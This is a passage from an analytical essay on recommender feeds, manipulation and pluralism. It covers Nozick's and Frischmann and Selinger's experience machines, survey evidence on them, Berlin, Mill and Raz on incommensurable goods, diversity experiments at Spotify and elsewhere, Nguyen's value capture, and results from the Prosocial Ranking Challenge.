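| Graff | Wrong, if the company could have predicted the risk to his autonomy | Wrong, if the clips are still likely to disrupt his plans | Wrong only if there is still a predictable risk to his autonomy |
| Brown | Frustrates his second-order desires | Frustrates his second-order desires | Doesn't frustrate his second-order desires |

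The first version is the most common in practice if feeds usually exploit people's moods without anyone planning it. Susser and colleagues' definition is the least useful for this version, and Graff's account is the most useful because it depends on what the company could have foreseen. In the second version, full disclosure means the influence is no longer manipulation under the first definition, but it doesn't help Martin carry out his plans or satisfy his second-order desires.

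The accounts disagree most about the third version. Susser and colleagues object to the way the company influences Martin, so on their view the harm remains even though he is glad. On Brown's view, his being glad largely removes the harm. For Graff, the answer depends on whether Martin can still recognise good reasons to do something else, and on whether he gave up the choir because he thought about it and changed his mind or because the feed kept him at home until he stopped thinking about it.

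## What would be lost if the machine made everyone happy?

If the feed keeps Martin at home until he forgets about the choir, he may end up content. Critics can still object that the company profits from his evenings whether or not they are good for him. But suppose someone perfected the software's objective, so that it raised people's happiness and ignored revenue. Much of the case against feeds would disappear, and any remaining objection would have to be about something other than greed.

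### Nozick's machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines scientists who can stimulate a person's brain so that she feels as though she is writing a great novel or making a friend, while her body floats in a tank. She chooses two years of experiences at a time from a large library, coming out briefly between choices, and while inside she believes the experiences are really happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay out. In a 1989 version, she enters for life.

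Nozick argues against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. A hedonist should plug into the machine, but Nozick thinks most of us would refuse, and he gives three reasons. People want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality that other people didn't make.

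Further machines could make up for some of these losses. One might turn the user into any sort of person she would like to be, and another might produce whatever results she would have achieved in the world. Nozick finds such machines disturbing because they would live people's lives for them. He thinks a tank that held everyone in one shared illusion might be less objectionable than a private illusion, but still objectionable.

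### A machine without a plug

Nozick's question is about one person's good, and that person can refuse the machine. In *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, Frischmann and Selinger (2020) imagine a machine that people don't get to choose. Large companies gradually connect smart devices and surroundings until one automated system covers everywhere people live. The system would give every person as much happiness as possible, measured moment by moment and added up over a lifetime, at the lowest social cost. Frischmann and Selinger call it the Experience Machine n.0 and ask whether someone with the power to build it should do so.

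Nobody in this world has to float in a tank. The streets, meals and friends can all be real, so much of Nozick's complaint about illusion no longer applies. Their argument against building it runs roughly as follows:

1. The system seeks the most happiness at the lowest cost.
2. People's happiness depends partly on their tastes and expectations, which adapt to their surroundings.
3. It is often cheaper to shape tastes and lower expectations than to give people what they already want, so a system that controls their surroundings will do that.
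4. The system would then be setting people's ends for them, even if they felt that they had chosen freely.
5. Nobody could opt out, so building the system would amount to forcing everyone to plug into Nozick's machine.
6. People hold different, justifiable views of a good life, and a commitment to pluralism requires a world in which they can pursue them.
7. So nobody should build the system, and the surroundings people do build should leave them two freedoms: freedom from engineered determinism and the freedom to be off.

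A toy calculation shows why a system like this would lower people's expectations. Suppose Martin's happiness with an evening is what he gets out of it minus what he expected. He expects 8 and gets 5, so he is 3 points short. The system could raise the evening to 9 by finding him a choir, a lift across town and someone to sit with, at a cost of £20. Or it could lower his expectations to 4 by showing him a few weeks of clips about people who are happy alone, which costs pennies. Both leave him 1 point ahead, so the system chooses the clips because they cost less. Optimising for happiness therefore creates an influence incentive, as optimising for clicks does.

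The example depends on the system counting costs, since the two methods would tie if money were no object. Some misery, such as toothache, also has little to do with expectations, so the system would still need dentists to relieve it. But Frischmann and Selinger object to the system deciding which tastes to cultivate, whether people end up as happy sages or contented fools. They allow that the system might fill the world with sages, if refined tastes produced enough extra pleasure to cover the cost of cultivating them.

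Frischmann and Selinger describe people under engineered determinism as performing their lives instead of living them. Engineered determinism is a narrower idea than the ordinary philosophical claim that everything has a cause. A sore throat might keep Martin away from the choir, but nobody gave it to him to change what he wants. In the machine, the system selects the causes of his desires because of the effects they will have on him. Frischmann and Selinger sometimes conflate the two ideas, especially when they appeal to free will, but their argument doesn't depend on the claim that people's choices are uncaused.

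Frischmann and Selinger describe the freedom to be off as freedom to live and develop in surroundings that don't settle in advance how people will turn out, and they say that it involves positive as well as negative liberty. Being able to switch a technology off is therefore not enough. Any of the students who wanted TikTok gone from their campus could delete the app, but doing so alone meant missing out. Freedom from engineered determinism also matters for people who stay on. Frischmann and Selinger want some slack in the influences on people's lives, not a life without influence.

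### Why a vote wouldn't settle it

Frischmann and Selinger say that a large majority vote to build the machine wouldn't justify it, because people's preferences depend on the surroundings they have lived in. Companies that introduced the system piece by piece over decades could accustom people to each stage, and so help create the majority that approved the final stage.

They also argue that deferring to people's choices makes sense only if those people can choose freely. If the voters can't, their approval carries little weight, and if they can, they would be wrong to deny later generations the same ability.

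The point about surroundings would also count against a vote to reject the machine, since that vote would reflect how the voters grew up too. The dilemma is more persuasive. Voters may be entitled to give up their own freedom, but their great-grandchildren can't agree to it, and once the machine has shaped those great-grandchildren, their contentment won't count as agreement either. This objection doesn't apply to an adult who wants to plug in alone. It also assumes that later generations would lose more by being unfree than they would gain by being happy, which a hedonist denies.

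Frischmann and Selinger put this case to the philosopher Peter Singer, who replied that he was "a sufficiently hardcore hedonist" to see democracy as a means, not an end. He said that he would rank the greatest possible happiness above democracy if every sentient being could really have it and it would never end, and that democracy has come nowhere near producing it.

Anyone who rejects the machine has to accept a great deal of suffering that it would have prevented. Frischmann and Selinger admit in a footnote that if the only alternative were the world as it is now, the choice might be very difficult, because the machine could give billions of people longer and happier lives. They answer that much better worlds are possible. That is probably true, but their case against the machine then depends on the chances of building one of those worlds.

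Singer's answer has two conditions. The machine would have to make all sentient beings happy, but the one described serves only humans. It would also have to work forever. A system that made people happy by neglecting animals, or that broke down after a century and left people unable to look after themselves, wouldn't meet his standard.

### Would people really refuse?

Frischmann and Selinger "strongly suspect" that few people would approve of building the machine, at least on reflection. They rely partly on the common reaction to Nozick's case. Weijers tested that reaction in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) by giving a version of the case to 79 students, of whom 66 (84%) chose reality.

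Many of them may just have been reluctant to give up the life they had. This would be status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. To test for it, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard told students they were already living in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, only 13% chose reality.

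That figure is much less impressive than it looks. Weijers (2018) notes in *Experience Machine Experiments* that it comes from three students out of 24, and that the reality offered to them was a maximum-security prison. A fairer version told people only that their life outside was nothing like the one they knew, and 59% of them stayed in the machine. That is still far more than the 16% who chose the machine in Nozick's case, so status quo bias probably matters, although leaving would also have meant giving up everyone they loved.

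Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking students to advise a stranger who had already spent half of his life in a machine. This time 55% recommended the machine, roughly 40 percentage points more than in Nozick's version. About 16 of those points came from removing distractions from the story, 12 from choosing for a stranger, and 12 from the years the stranger had already spent inside. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken the bias, but on these figures the bias explains some of the refusals, not most.

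People's answers also depend on what happens to their family and friends. In Weijers's later survey of 140 Americans, 42% thought they should accept a permanent place in a machine. The figure was 68% in a second group of 101, whose scenario added that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own. So some of the apparent love of reality is a wish not to lose particular people, which nobody would have to do in a planet-wide machine.

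The two studies closest to Frischmann and Selinger's case had conflicting results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that acceptance rose from 29% to 53% when Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, which changes how people feel but not what they perceive. But when Inglis described a world in which every sentient being was connected to a source of constant pure pleasure, only 5.3% of respondents called it a good future to aim for. Neither scenario quite matches the planet-wide machine, because people could turn down the pill, and Inglis's machine supplies a heroin-like high without simulating a life.

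Frischmann and Selinger also consider a version in which life on the machine would feel exactly the same as life off it. A hedonist should be willing to choose by flipping a coin, and they doubt that most people would be. This is weaker evidence against hedonism than they think, because someone who chooses reality here gives up no happiness. Even a person who is 99% sure that only happiness matters has a reason to choose reality, in case something else matters too.

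These results damage Nozick's argument more than Frischmann and Selinger's, because Nozick needs most people to value reality for its own sake. Frischmann and Selinger need only disagreement, and the studies found plenty of it. If 42% of people would enter the machine and 58% wouldn't, a world where nobody can choose whether to enter forces the machine on the 58%. Arrieta Zefferino's *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* describes an experiment in which participants made choices on behalf of others. In those choices, 42% of participants treated a person's welfare as independent of what that person believed, 22% as depending only on beliefs, and 29% as depending on both.

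In Weijers's survey, people who had felt depressed more often in the past week were more willing to enter the machine. The analysis was exploratory and tested many possible predictors, so the result could be due to chance. If it holds, the people most confident in refusing the machine on everyone's behalf may be those with the least to gain from it.

### Everyone's tastes come from somewhere

Parents, schools and languages shaped people's preferences long before there were computers. Frischmann accepts this, and told The Economist in *Is technology re-engineering humanity?* that civilisations have re-engineered humanity for millennia. He and Selinger also concede that people resist the machine because of how earlier generations shaped them. They therefore need some way to distinguish the machine's influence from that of an ordinary childhood.

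The social theorist Jon Elster's work on adaptive preferences offers part of an answer. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, defines these as preferences formed in response to circumstances and opportunities, typically when people scale back their desires to match what they can get. Elster's example is the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If all that matters is whether preferences are satisfied, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion can't justify keeping them from him.

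Elster contrasts the fox with a Stoic or a Buddhist who deliberately learns to want less. They may end up with the same desires as the fox, but they chose the change and know why, whereas the fox's desires changed without his noticing. On this view, a preference loses authority when it comes from a process that the person neither chose nor noticed, and that adjusts desires to what is available instead of what is worth wanting.

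The fox in the fable fools himself, while the machine helps its users do so, but the same reasoning applies. If Martin wants quiet evenings because they were the easiest thing to make him want, his wish doesn't count in favour of quiet evenings or justify the machine. A system that can make people want whatever it provides will satisfy them under any arrangement, so their satisfaction gives no reason to prefer one arrangement to another.

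This can't mean that every adapted preference is worthless, and Breakey notes that few commentators go that far. A runner who ruins a knee and comes to love swimming has adapted to a limit, but her enjoyment is still real.

In *The Desire Machine*, Forrester (2024) imagines minor brain surgery that makes people want everything that actually happens. They have no frustrated desires left, and they sink into lethargy. The surgery is a mistake by the desires they had before it, but the best thing that could happen to them by the desires they have afterwards. Forrester argues that growing up raises the same difficulty, because nearly every change since childhood, including giving up the wish to be an astronaut, is also a mistake by the desires that came before it.

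Forrester's solution is that satisfying a desire benefits people more if its object is worth desiring. After the surgery, people would want every injustice in the world to happen, and satisfying that desire wouldn't do them much good. What is worth desiring can vary from one individual to another (dog food is worth desiring for a dog), so the theory allows for different kinds of life. But people's own desires are no longer the only standard, and political pluralists would want to know who applies the other one.

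A more modest test, in the spirit of Elster's, is whether people keep a preference once they learn where it came from and get their lost options back. The runner passes if her knee heals and she still prefers to swim. Martin can take the test by finding out how his feed works and accepting a lift to the choir. A woman brought up to put her husband's wishes first might fail it, so the test counts against some upbringings as well as machines, which seems right. The test's weakness is that a capable enough system could produce preferences that people would keep after any amount of explanation. The only protection against that is for people to have several influences that don't all serve one objective, which most children have and the machine's inhabitants would not.

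### Is there a slope?

Present feeds are far from the planet-wide machine. Several companies compete, none controls people's whole surroundings, and most of their objectives concern engagement more than happiness. Frischmann and Selinger accept that people aren't fully predictable and programmable, and most likely never will be. But they claim that we are on a "slippery sloped path" in that direction and could lose much of what matters without reaching its end.

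There is a slippery slope only if each step makes the next one more likely. Frischmann and Selinger suggest this might happen because people get used to each new intrusion and become readier to accept another, but they don't measure this in their chapter. To measure it, researchers would have to follow people for years and see whether their behaviour became less varied or they found it harder to manage without the software. More accurate predictions wouldn't be enough evidence, because models can improve without people changing.

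Experiments on feeds provide only a small part of this evidence. In one simulation, a recommender made users' tastes more alike, so the slope has at least a possible mechanism. Trials of real feeds mostly found small political effects or none, and were too short to show whether the feeds' influence is growing. Some habits have changed in the opposite direction. People have learned to ignore banner advertisements, and most iPhone users refuse tracking when given the choice.

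Reviewers have disagreed about how well *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), the book that the chapter comes from, makes its case. In a review published by the London School of Economics, Ignas Kalpokas wrote that talk of a slippery slope may look alarmist at first but that the book supports it well with examples from homes, schools and workplaces. He found the book's remedy, a "new humanism", abstract and underdeveloped. The examples show that monitoring has spread to many parts of life. They are weaker evidence that one kind of monitoring leads to the next, since companies might have adopted each kind separately because sensors became cheap.

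Riggio (2018), in *Humanity's Halting Problem*, praises the book's account of how Silicon Valley makes money but calls the slippery slope a textbook fallacy that lumps distinct actions together. That is a little harsh, because a slippery slope argument isn't a fallacy if it has a working mechanism. Riggio's better complaint is that a slope sounds like a feature of the landscape, so the image hides both the businesses building these systems and people's power to resist them. Riggio prefers to say that companies build new "paths of least resistance" and profit when people take them. Frischmann and Selinger say in the chapter that they aren't trying to blame a master planner, but particular firms can be making particular decisions without one.

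Riggio also thinks the book rushes its boldest proposal, which is to stop third parties from benefiting when users click "agree". Riggio believes this would outlaw data mining and make the business models of Facebook and Google effectively illegal, yet the book gives it only a few pages.

The thought experiment is useful even if there is no slope. People who dislike engagement as an objective often suggest replacing it with well-being. Suppose the engineers of Martin's app trained it to raise the score he gives his mood each night. It might learn to send him to the choir, or it might learn that he gives higher scores once he stops hoping for company. The engineers could not tell from the scores alone which had happened.

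## Can one measure serve many ways of living?

Even if the nightly mood score measured Martin's life perfectly, the engineers would have to use the same kind of score for everyone. One user spends the evening with a novel and feels calm. Another argues at a council meeting and comes home angry but glad she went. A third sits with a dying neighbour and comes home miserable, though he wouldn't have wanted to be anywhere else. A mood score ranks the evening with the novel highest and the evening with the neighbour lowest, and the third user would reject that ranking.

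Replacing mood with a better measure may not help, because arguments from the philosophers Isaiah Berlin, John Stuart Mill and Joseph Raz suggest that optimising for any single measure threatens pluralism. None of them was writing about recommender systems, so each argument needs testing against what feeds do.

### Goods without a common scale

Berlin ended *Two Concepts of Liberty* by arguing that people's ultimate aims sometimes conflict, and that choosing one then means giving up something of real value. No formula can show that the loss was worth it, because the goods can't be measured on a common scale.

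Raz gave a test for incommensurability in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose Martin can't rank an evening at the choir above or below an evening with his sister. If the two were exactly equal, adding a free drink at the choir would make that evening better. If it doesn't, then neither evening is better, and they aren't equal either. A score can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

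Something still has to come first in a feed, just as Martin has to do something on Thursday. Picking the choir is a decision about what sort of life to lead, and it is his to make. A company whose software puts the choir first can't defend that ranking as the right answer, because there isn't one. It needs some other justification, such as his agreement.

Some ranking is compatible with Berlin's argument. Newspaper editors order stories without a common scale, and few readers feel wronged. Many choices in a feed, such as between two clips about boats, involve no deep conflict. The argument matters most where scoring items means trading one kind of good for another, such as being informed for being calm.

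### Different feeds, same aim

Defenders of feeds can reply that personalisation gives everyone something different, which sounds like the opposite of imposing one way of life.

Viewing time is a poor measure of how well a video app serves people who use videos as a means to something away from the screen. A monk might want ten minutes of chant before he prays, a nurse something soothing to help her sleep, and a teenager a lesson on a guitar chord. An app that maximises viewing time will tend to offer the monk another hour of chant, the nurse a thriller and the teenager a string of famous solos. The three feeds have no clip in common, but the app chose every clip by the same rule. That rule serves all three people badly because the monk has to stop watching to pray, the nurse to sleep and the teenager to practise.

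A uniform aim need not threaten pluralism if people with different goals would all do well under it. For example, a postal service tries to deliver every letter quickly, which suits monks and nurses equally well because it doesn't interfere with what they write.

### Adding more values to the score

Engineers can also put several values into one score. They might rate each evening for company, rest and learning, multiply each rating by a weight and add the results, with different weights for different people. This is a serious reply to Berlin. The weights make explicit how much rest compensates for a loss of company, and people can criticise them. But a longer formula doesn't always contain more values. X's ranking adds up dozens of predictions, nearly all about what users will do on X.

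Even a formula with the right values in it can leave something out. Suppose Martin rates three evenings out of 10:

| Evening | Company | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| Choir | 9 | 1 |
| Book at home | 1 | 9 |
| Supper with his sister | 4 | 4 |

If company has weight w and rest has weight 1 − w, the choir scores 1 + 8w, the book scores 9 − 8w and supper always scores 4. The choir and the book score 5 each with equal weights, and one of them scores more with any other weights, so supper never comes first, although someone who wanted a little of both could sensibly choose it. Multiplying the ratings instead of adding them gives 9, 9 and 16, which puts supper first, but then someone has to choose the formula as well as the weights.

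Some considerations don't behave like quantities. If Martin has promised to see his sister, the promise rules out the choir unless something serious comes up, rather than just adding a few points to supper. Engineers can write a rule for promises, but only for those they know about, and a value nobody has measured gets a weight of zero. A total also doesn't show what Martin gave up, which Berlin thought was a real loss even when the choice was reasonable.

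### Experiments in living

Designers who use weights learned from Martin's past also assume that he already knows what he values. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people often don't. Nobody can tell in advance which ways of life will turn out well, and what suits one person may stifle another. Societies therefore need what he called "experiments of living", in which people try unusual lives and others learn from the results. Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* applies Mill's comparison of human nature to "a tree, which requires to grow and develop itself on all sides". It argues that records of people's past behaviour can't show who they are trying to become.

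That is true of the records, but recommendations based on them can still lead someone to experiment. Ellie House learned something about herself from Netflix and Spotify recommendations, and a teenager in a small town may find beekeepers or Buddhists online she would never have met at school. The difficulty is greater for ways of living that few people have tried, because a system that learns from similar users has few of them to learn from.

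In Mill's experiments in living, people decide what to try and live with the outcome for years, while their neighbours judge it by many standards. Companies also run many experiments, but they choose what to test and judge the outcome of an A/B test by their own measure, often within a week or two.

A recommender can fail people with uncommon tastes even when it isn't designed to make money. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) models a system that is designed to benefit its users but must infer their tastes from imperfect evidence. Suppose 100 people in 1,000 prefer folk songs, the other 900 prefer pop, and the evidence is right 80% of the time. The evidence will correctly identify 80 people as folk fans, but it will also misidentify 180 pop fans as folk fans. Someone identified as a folk fan is therefore more likely to prefer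 pop. The system satisfies the most people by recommending pop to everyone, so none of the folk fans are recommended the music they prefer.

Better evidence changes the result. If the evidence is right 95% of the time, it points to folk for 95 folk fans and 45 pop fans, so 140 people get folk songs although only 100 want them. This is a counterexample to Haupt's claim that a minority's favourites can never get more than the minority's share of recommendations if the errors are symmetric between the two groups. The model does show that a small group can go unserved when the evidence about it is poor, and evidence is likely to be poorest for new ways of living.

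### Many items, few options

Raz thought that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options, and that having many options may not be enough. He imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food, who can decide only things like when to eat and sleep. He also imagined a woman on a desert island, constantly hunted by a fierce animal, whose every decision is about survival. Both make choices all day, but neither has much control over how they live. Options also need to differ in kind. Someone who can pick any of a hundred identical houses has less choice than someone who can pick between a flat in town and a house in the suburbs. Some options must also be worthwhile, because Raz saw little value in choosing freely among bad ones.

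By this standard, Martin's feed gives him little variety, because its thousands of clips all offer the same way to spend an evening. He may still be autonomous, since the feed is only part of his life and he can still join the choir. The feed would do more damage if it made his other options disappear. As Raz stressed, many options depend on other people taking part. If enough singers stay at home with their phones, the choir will close, and Martin will lose it whether or not he uses the app. But the app might also help the choir find new singers, and the experiments on feeds don't show which effect is larger.

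A political pluralist may also object that someone has to judge which options are worthwhile. Raz accepted that governments could make that judgement, but the idea of a company selecting worthwhile lives for its users is less appealing. The requirement that options differ in kind is easier to accept, because nobody has to judge which kind is best.

### Variety as a right

One moral argument for diversity in recommendations doesn't depend on whether users enjoy it. Under this argument, users have two rights, both based on autonomy. One protects the person a user will become. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, which parents violate if they close off opportunities the child will need as an adult. Adults have a similar power over their own later selves, who can't object to what happens now. If a recommender relies only on a user's past choices,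 it keeps offering the interests they already have and makes them less likely to find others.

Users also have a right to be treated as individuals. A recommender that relies only on the choices of people similar to Martin treats him as an example of a group and ignores that he may decide differently. Together, these rights forbid basing recommendations entirely on his past or his group.

Adding variety to a feed also steers people, but every feed has to offer something, so this is not a reason to prefer a narrow one. Users may ignore the unfamiliar items, but the case for variety depends only on their having the chance to choose them. A greater weakness is that this case clearly applies only against systems with no variety at all, while real platforms usually leave some room for exploration. It also matters how much of a person's world the feed makes up. Narrow music recommendations do little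 to limit the future options of someone who hears other songs at work and at friends' houses.

The argument also leaves open how much variety is enough, and engineers need a number. One common measure is the average difference between every pair of items in a list. A cooking clip, a chess clip and a boat clip would score well, but by Raz's standard they offer Martin little variety, because he would spend the evening on his sofa whichever he watched.

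### Wider for each person, narrower for the group

Eli Pariser's book *The Filter Bubble* (2011) popularised the fear that personalisation would surround each person with more of the same. Other critics feared that recommendations would push everyone towards the same hits. To show how individual and group variety can move in opposite directions, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, imagine four users and four items. The table gives their example and adds a third pattern:

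| Pattern | What the four people choose | Items per person | Items across the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tastes | A, B, C, D | 1 | 4 |
| Shared hits | AB, AB, AB, AB | 2 | 2 |
| Own taste plus a common item | AE, BE, CE, DE | 2 | 5 |

A recommender that draws people away from their separate tastes and towards the same popular items can widen the range of things each person chooses while narrowing the range chosen across the group. This can easily happen because the system has the most data about items that many people have already chosen.

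For two weeks in 2019, Spotify showed ten podcasts to each of 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. Some saw podcasts chosen from their music history, while others saw the most popular ones among people of their age, gender and country. Holtz and colleagues report that the personalised suggestions increased podcast streams by 28.90%. They also measured individual diversity, or how evenly a person's listening was spread over 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime. Among people who played at least one podcast, personalisation lowered individual diversity by 11.51% and increased differences between people by 5.96%.

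Personalisation also drew in more listeners, so the two groups of listeners weren't strictly comparable. But the researchers estimated that diversity fell even for people who would have listened either way. There was also a weaker narrowing in the podcasts people found elsewhere in the app. The experiment compared more personalisation with less, so it can't show how varied people's listening would have been without recommendations.

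An earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar found the reverse, that each person's choices stayed as varied or became more varied while the group's became more concentrated. Holtz and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in the algorithms, the settings and the measures of diversity. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) also found that most of the recommenders it tested widened the range of individuals' purchases and narrowed the group's, though the range hardly changed for people who bought little.

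How much recommendations make people's choices converge depends partly on the platform and partly on the algorithm its designers choose. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated two years of shopping and listening, starting from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. It varied the share of choices taken from recommendations from 0% to 100%. Across that range, the overlap between Amazon customers' purchases more than doubled with three of the eight algorithms tested, while overlap on Last.fm rose by about 15% at most. On Amazon, raising the share from 20% to 80% with one algorithm increased purchases of coffee, the most popular item, by 36% and cut those of electrical outlets by 86.4%. An algorithm that suggested items similar to a customer's earlier purchases sent more demand to niche products.

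Heavier reliance on recommendations often left individuals with a wider range of purchases at the end of the two years. But individual diversity fell steadily within each simulation, so Barlacchi and colleagues call the apparent gain illusory. This goes too far as a criticism of recommenders. Diversity fell at every level of reliance tested, including zero, so recommendations can't be the only cause. The simulated customers also tended to return to what they had bought before.

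People can gain variety and common ground at the same time, as in the table's third pattern. In autumn 2024 The Washington Post randomly gave some readers who searched its site an AI-written answer above the usual results. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 37,561 readers and found that those with AI answers consumed 69% more information on widely read topics. They also spread their reading over the equivalent of 5.55 topics each, compared with 4.58 for other readers. However, these figures assume that people read every answer shown on their screen. When the researchers counted only the articles people opened, the AI answers didn't significantly change the spread of each person's topics. Search is also a less demanding test than a feed, because readers choose the subject themselves.

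Giving people control over a recommender can have mixed effects. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) tested a political news recommender that let users see and change the interests it had inferred. Many moved their feeds from the left or right to the centre, and these more moderate feeds were also less politically diverse. Others chose more extreme news.

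### When the score becomes the value

Someone can read and watch widely and still judge her life by one number. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple who, on a long-planned holiday, kept refusing to go to the opera with a friend because they wouldn't get enough steps on their Fitbits. Value capture happens when someone whose values are rich, or still forming, meets a simplified version of them and lets it dominate her decisions without adapting it. A walker who counts steps for her health, and gives up counting when her knees hurt, is using the number as a rough guide, which isn't value capture.

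Nguyen's example of American law schools shows how a single measure can reduce variety across a profession. According to the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, schools once pursued different missions, such as academic research, corporate law or serving poor communities nearby. Then the magazine US News & World Report began ranking them by one formula. A school that put effort into work the formula didn't count fell in the rankings, and donors and applicants lost interest. Most schools gave up their distinctive missions. Some administrators may have privately kept their old values and followed the rankings only so their schools would survive. Many applicants, though, seem to have adopted the ranking as their own aim instead of working out what they wanted from a legal education.

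Nguyen objects to value capture because ready-made values fit people badly. The objection doesn't depend on a lack of consent, which people can give, or on the values coming from others, as everyone's do. When Nguyen took up rock climbing and tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty, the experience was miserable. Climbing became a pleasure once the aim was to find elegant routes and move well on them. People discover what suits them through adjustments like this, but they can't adjust a metric that has to mean the same thing everywhere. Medieval England measured land in hides, the amount needed to support a family, which varied with the soil. A distant official can add up acres more easily, but they are a poorer measure of what land is worth to the people living on it.

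Likes and follower counts can become goals in themselves, as acres can. A user may join a social network to make friends and end up chasing followers. People can adopt a number as a goal only if they see it, and viewers don't see their predicted viewing time. Authors see their likes and replies, and those who chase them also end up posting what the formula ranks highly. If Martin's app showed him his mood score every night, he might start avoiding whatever lowered it, including visits to a dying neighbour.

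White uses a further idea of Nguyen's, value collapse, to explain how feeds and targeted advertising can harm people who remain in control of their attention. The argument runs as follows:

1. People pay attention to what they value.
2. A simple, explicit value puts a sharp boundary around what seems worth noticing.
3. The experiences that might show them what the value leaves out mostly fall outside that boundary.
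4. So they have little motive to notice what is missing, and the simple value becomes more firmly established.

On this account, a user who cares only about followers could look up from the phone at any time but sees no reason to. White extends the argument to advertising, which associates hopes such as friendship or success with particular products. An advertisement can strengthen that association even if no one clicks on it, and a few large platforms can spread the same associations across a whole population.

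The evidence for value collapse is thin. White relies partly on the experiment with a colour linked to money, which shows that things rewarded in the past attract attention, but not that people stop caring about other things. White also admits that laboratory conditions are unlike life online. The time-limit experiment is evidence against value collapse, because most participants set limits and so could still see that something was missing. But people whose values had fully collapsed wouldn't want to set a limit or have anything to complain about, so the harm is hard to detect with surveys.

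Nguyen would keep some shared measures. Vaccination campaigns and cuts in carbon emissions need clear targets that millions of people can follow, and the loss of detail is worth it. A shared definition of good exercise or good music brings much less benefit. Nguyen therefore proposes "value federalism", in which large groups set some values and small communities or individuals set others.

Letting users vote on a platform's measure wouldn't remove the problem. In a lightly fictionalised case, Nguyen describes university humanities departments that joined forces against budget cuts and agreed to press for 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour on the staff. Nguyen also wanted to push for creative work, but the group had no way to track it over the years. The members set their own targets and still had to leave out what they couldn't count. A platform's users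 would face the same pressure on a far larger scale.

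## Can feeds be built that leave people freer?

No measure will capture everything a platform's users care about, but a platform can still use a better one than viewing time. KGI's *Better Feeds Algorithms That Put People First* (2025), a report by an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, argues that there are many ways to rank besides today's feeds and chronological order, the usual suggested replacement, and calls the choice between those two a false one. Platforms also have a commercial reason to avoid chronological order. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that in experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently spend more time on a platform and are more likely to stay with it in the long run.

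In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) compared five other ways of ranking. They held a competition for algorithms that might benefit society, chose three entries and added two of their own. They recruited 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer and had installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. Participants were randomly assigned either to keep their ordinary feeds or to have them altered by one of the five algorithms for six months around the 2024 presidential election. The table gives the effects on polarisation and user experience in standard deviations, and on active time in minutes a day. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

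| Ranker | Polarisation | User experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise constructive posts | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Raise constructive posts, lower hostile ones | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Swap in posts that challenge stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Swap in political posts both parties might value | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
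| Add reliable news | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five pooled | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

The team had registered ten main outcomes in advance, and only the three in the table changed detectably. Well-being, empathy for the other party, knowledge of the news and support for political violence did not.

The fall in polarisation is small. At the start, people felt about 40 degrees warmer towards their own party than towards the other, on a 100-point scale. That gap narrowed by 1.5 degrees, which is significant only at the 10% level. The team equates this with two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. At the yearly rate that Allcott and colleagues cite, the change in the full index equals little more than one year of that rise.

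User experience got slightly worse. The index for this measures whether people recently had a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, or saw something that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world. This result would remain significant after a strict correction for testing ten outcomes, but the fall in polarisation would not. Most of the decline in experience came from adding news and challenging stereotypes. The ranker that ranked hostile posts lower reduced polarisation without a detectable loss in experience.

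The pooled figures for time match the combined figures for the first two rankers to within a thousandth of a minute, so they probably contain little information about the other three. The simple average of the five rankers' effects on time spent on X is a rise of 0.13 minutes a day, less than half the headline figure. Total time across the three platforms fell by about 2%, from roughly 8.5 minutes a day, but the fall wasn't significant at the 5% level. It is far smaller than the 30% loss in Carroll's simulation, though a 2% fall would still matter to a company that counts a 1% gain as a success.

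The experiment may understate what a platform could achieve, because it didn't change feeds on phones and gave people no reason to change what they posted. If a platform used such a ranker for everyone, people who now profit from outrage might write different kinds of posts. The team expects this, but the experiment couldn't test it.

### Rewarding approval across a divide

Several of these rankers use bridging, which favours posts that people on both sides of a divide can value. The fourth ranker in the table is the clearest case. It used a language model to estimate, from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging the average Democrat and the average Republican would each find a post. The ranker replaced political posts in users' feeds with ones that scored at least 3 for both groups, giving priority to posts whose lower score was highest.

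Suppose post A scores 5 with Democrats and 1 with Republicans, while post B scores 3 with each. Both average 3, but a bridging algorithm that ranks posts by their lower score puts B first. A writer who wants to reach people therefore has to avoid alienating the other side.

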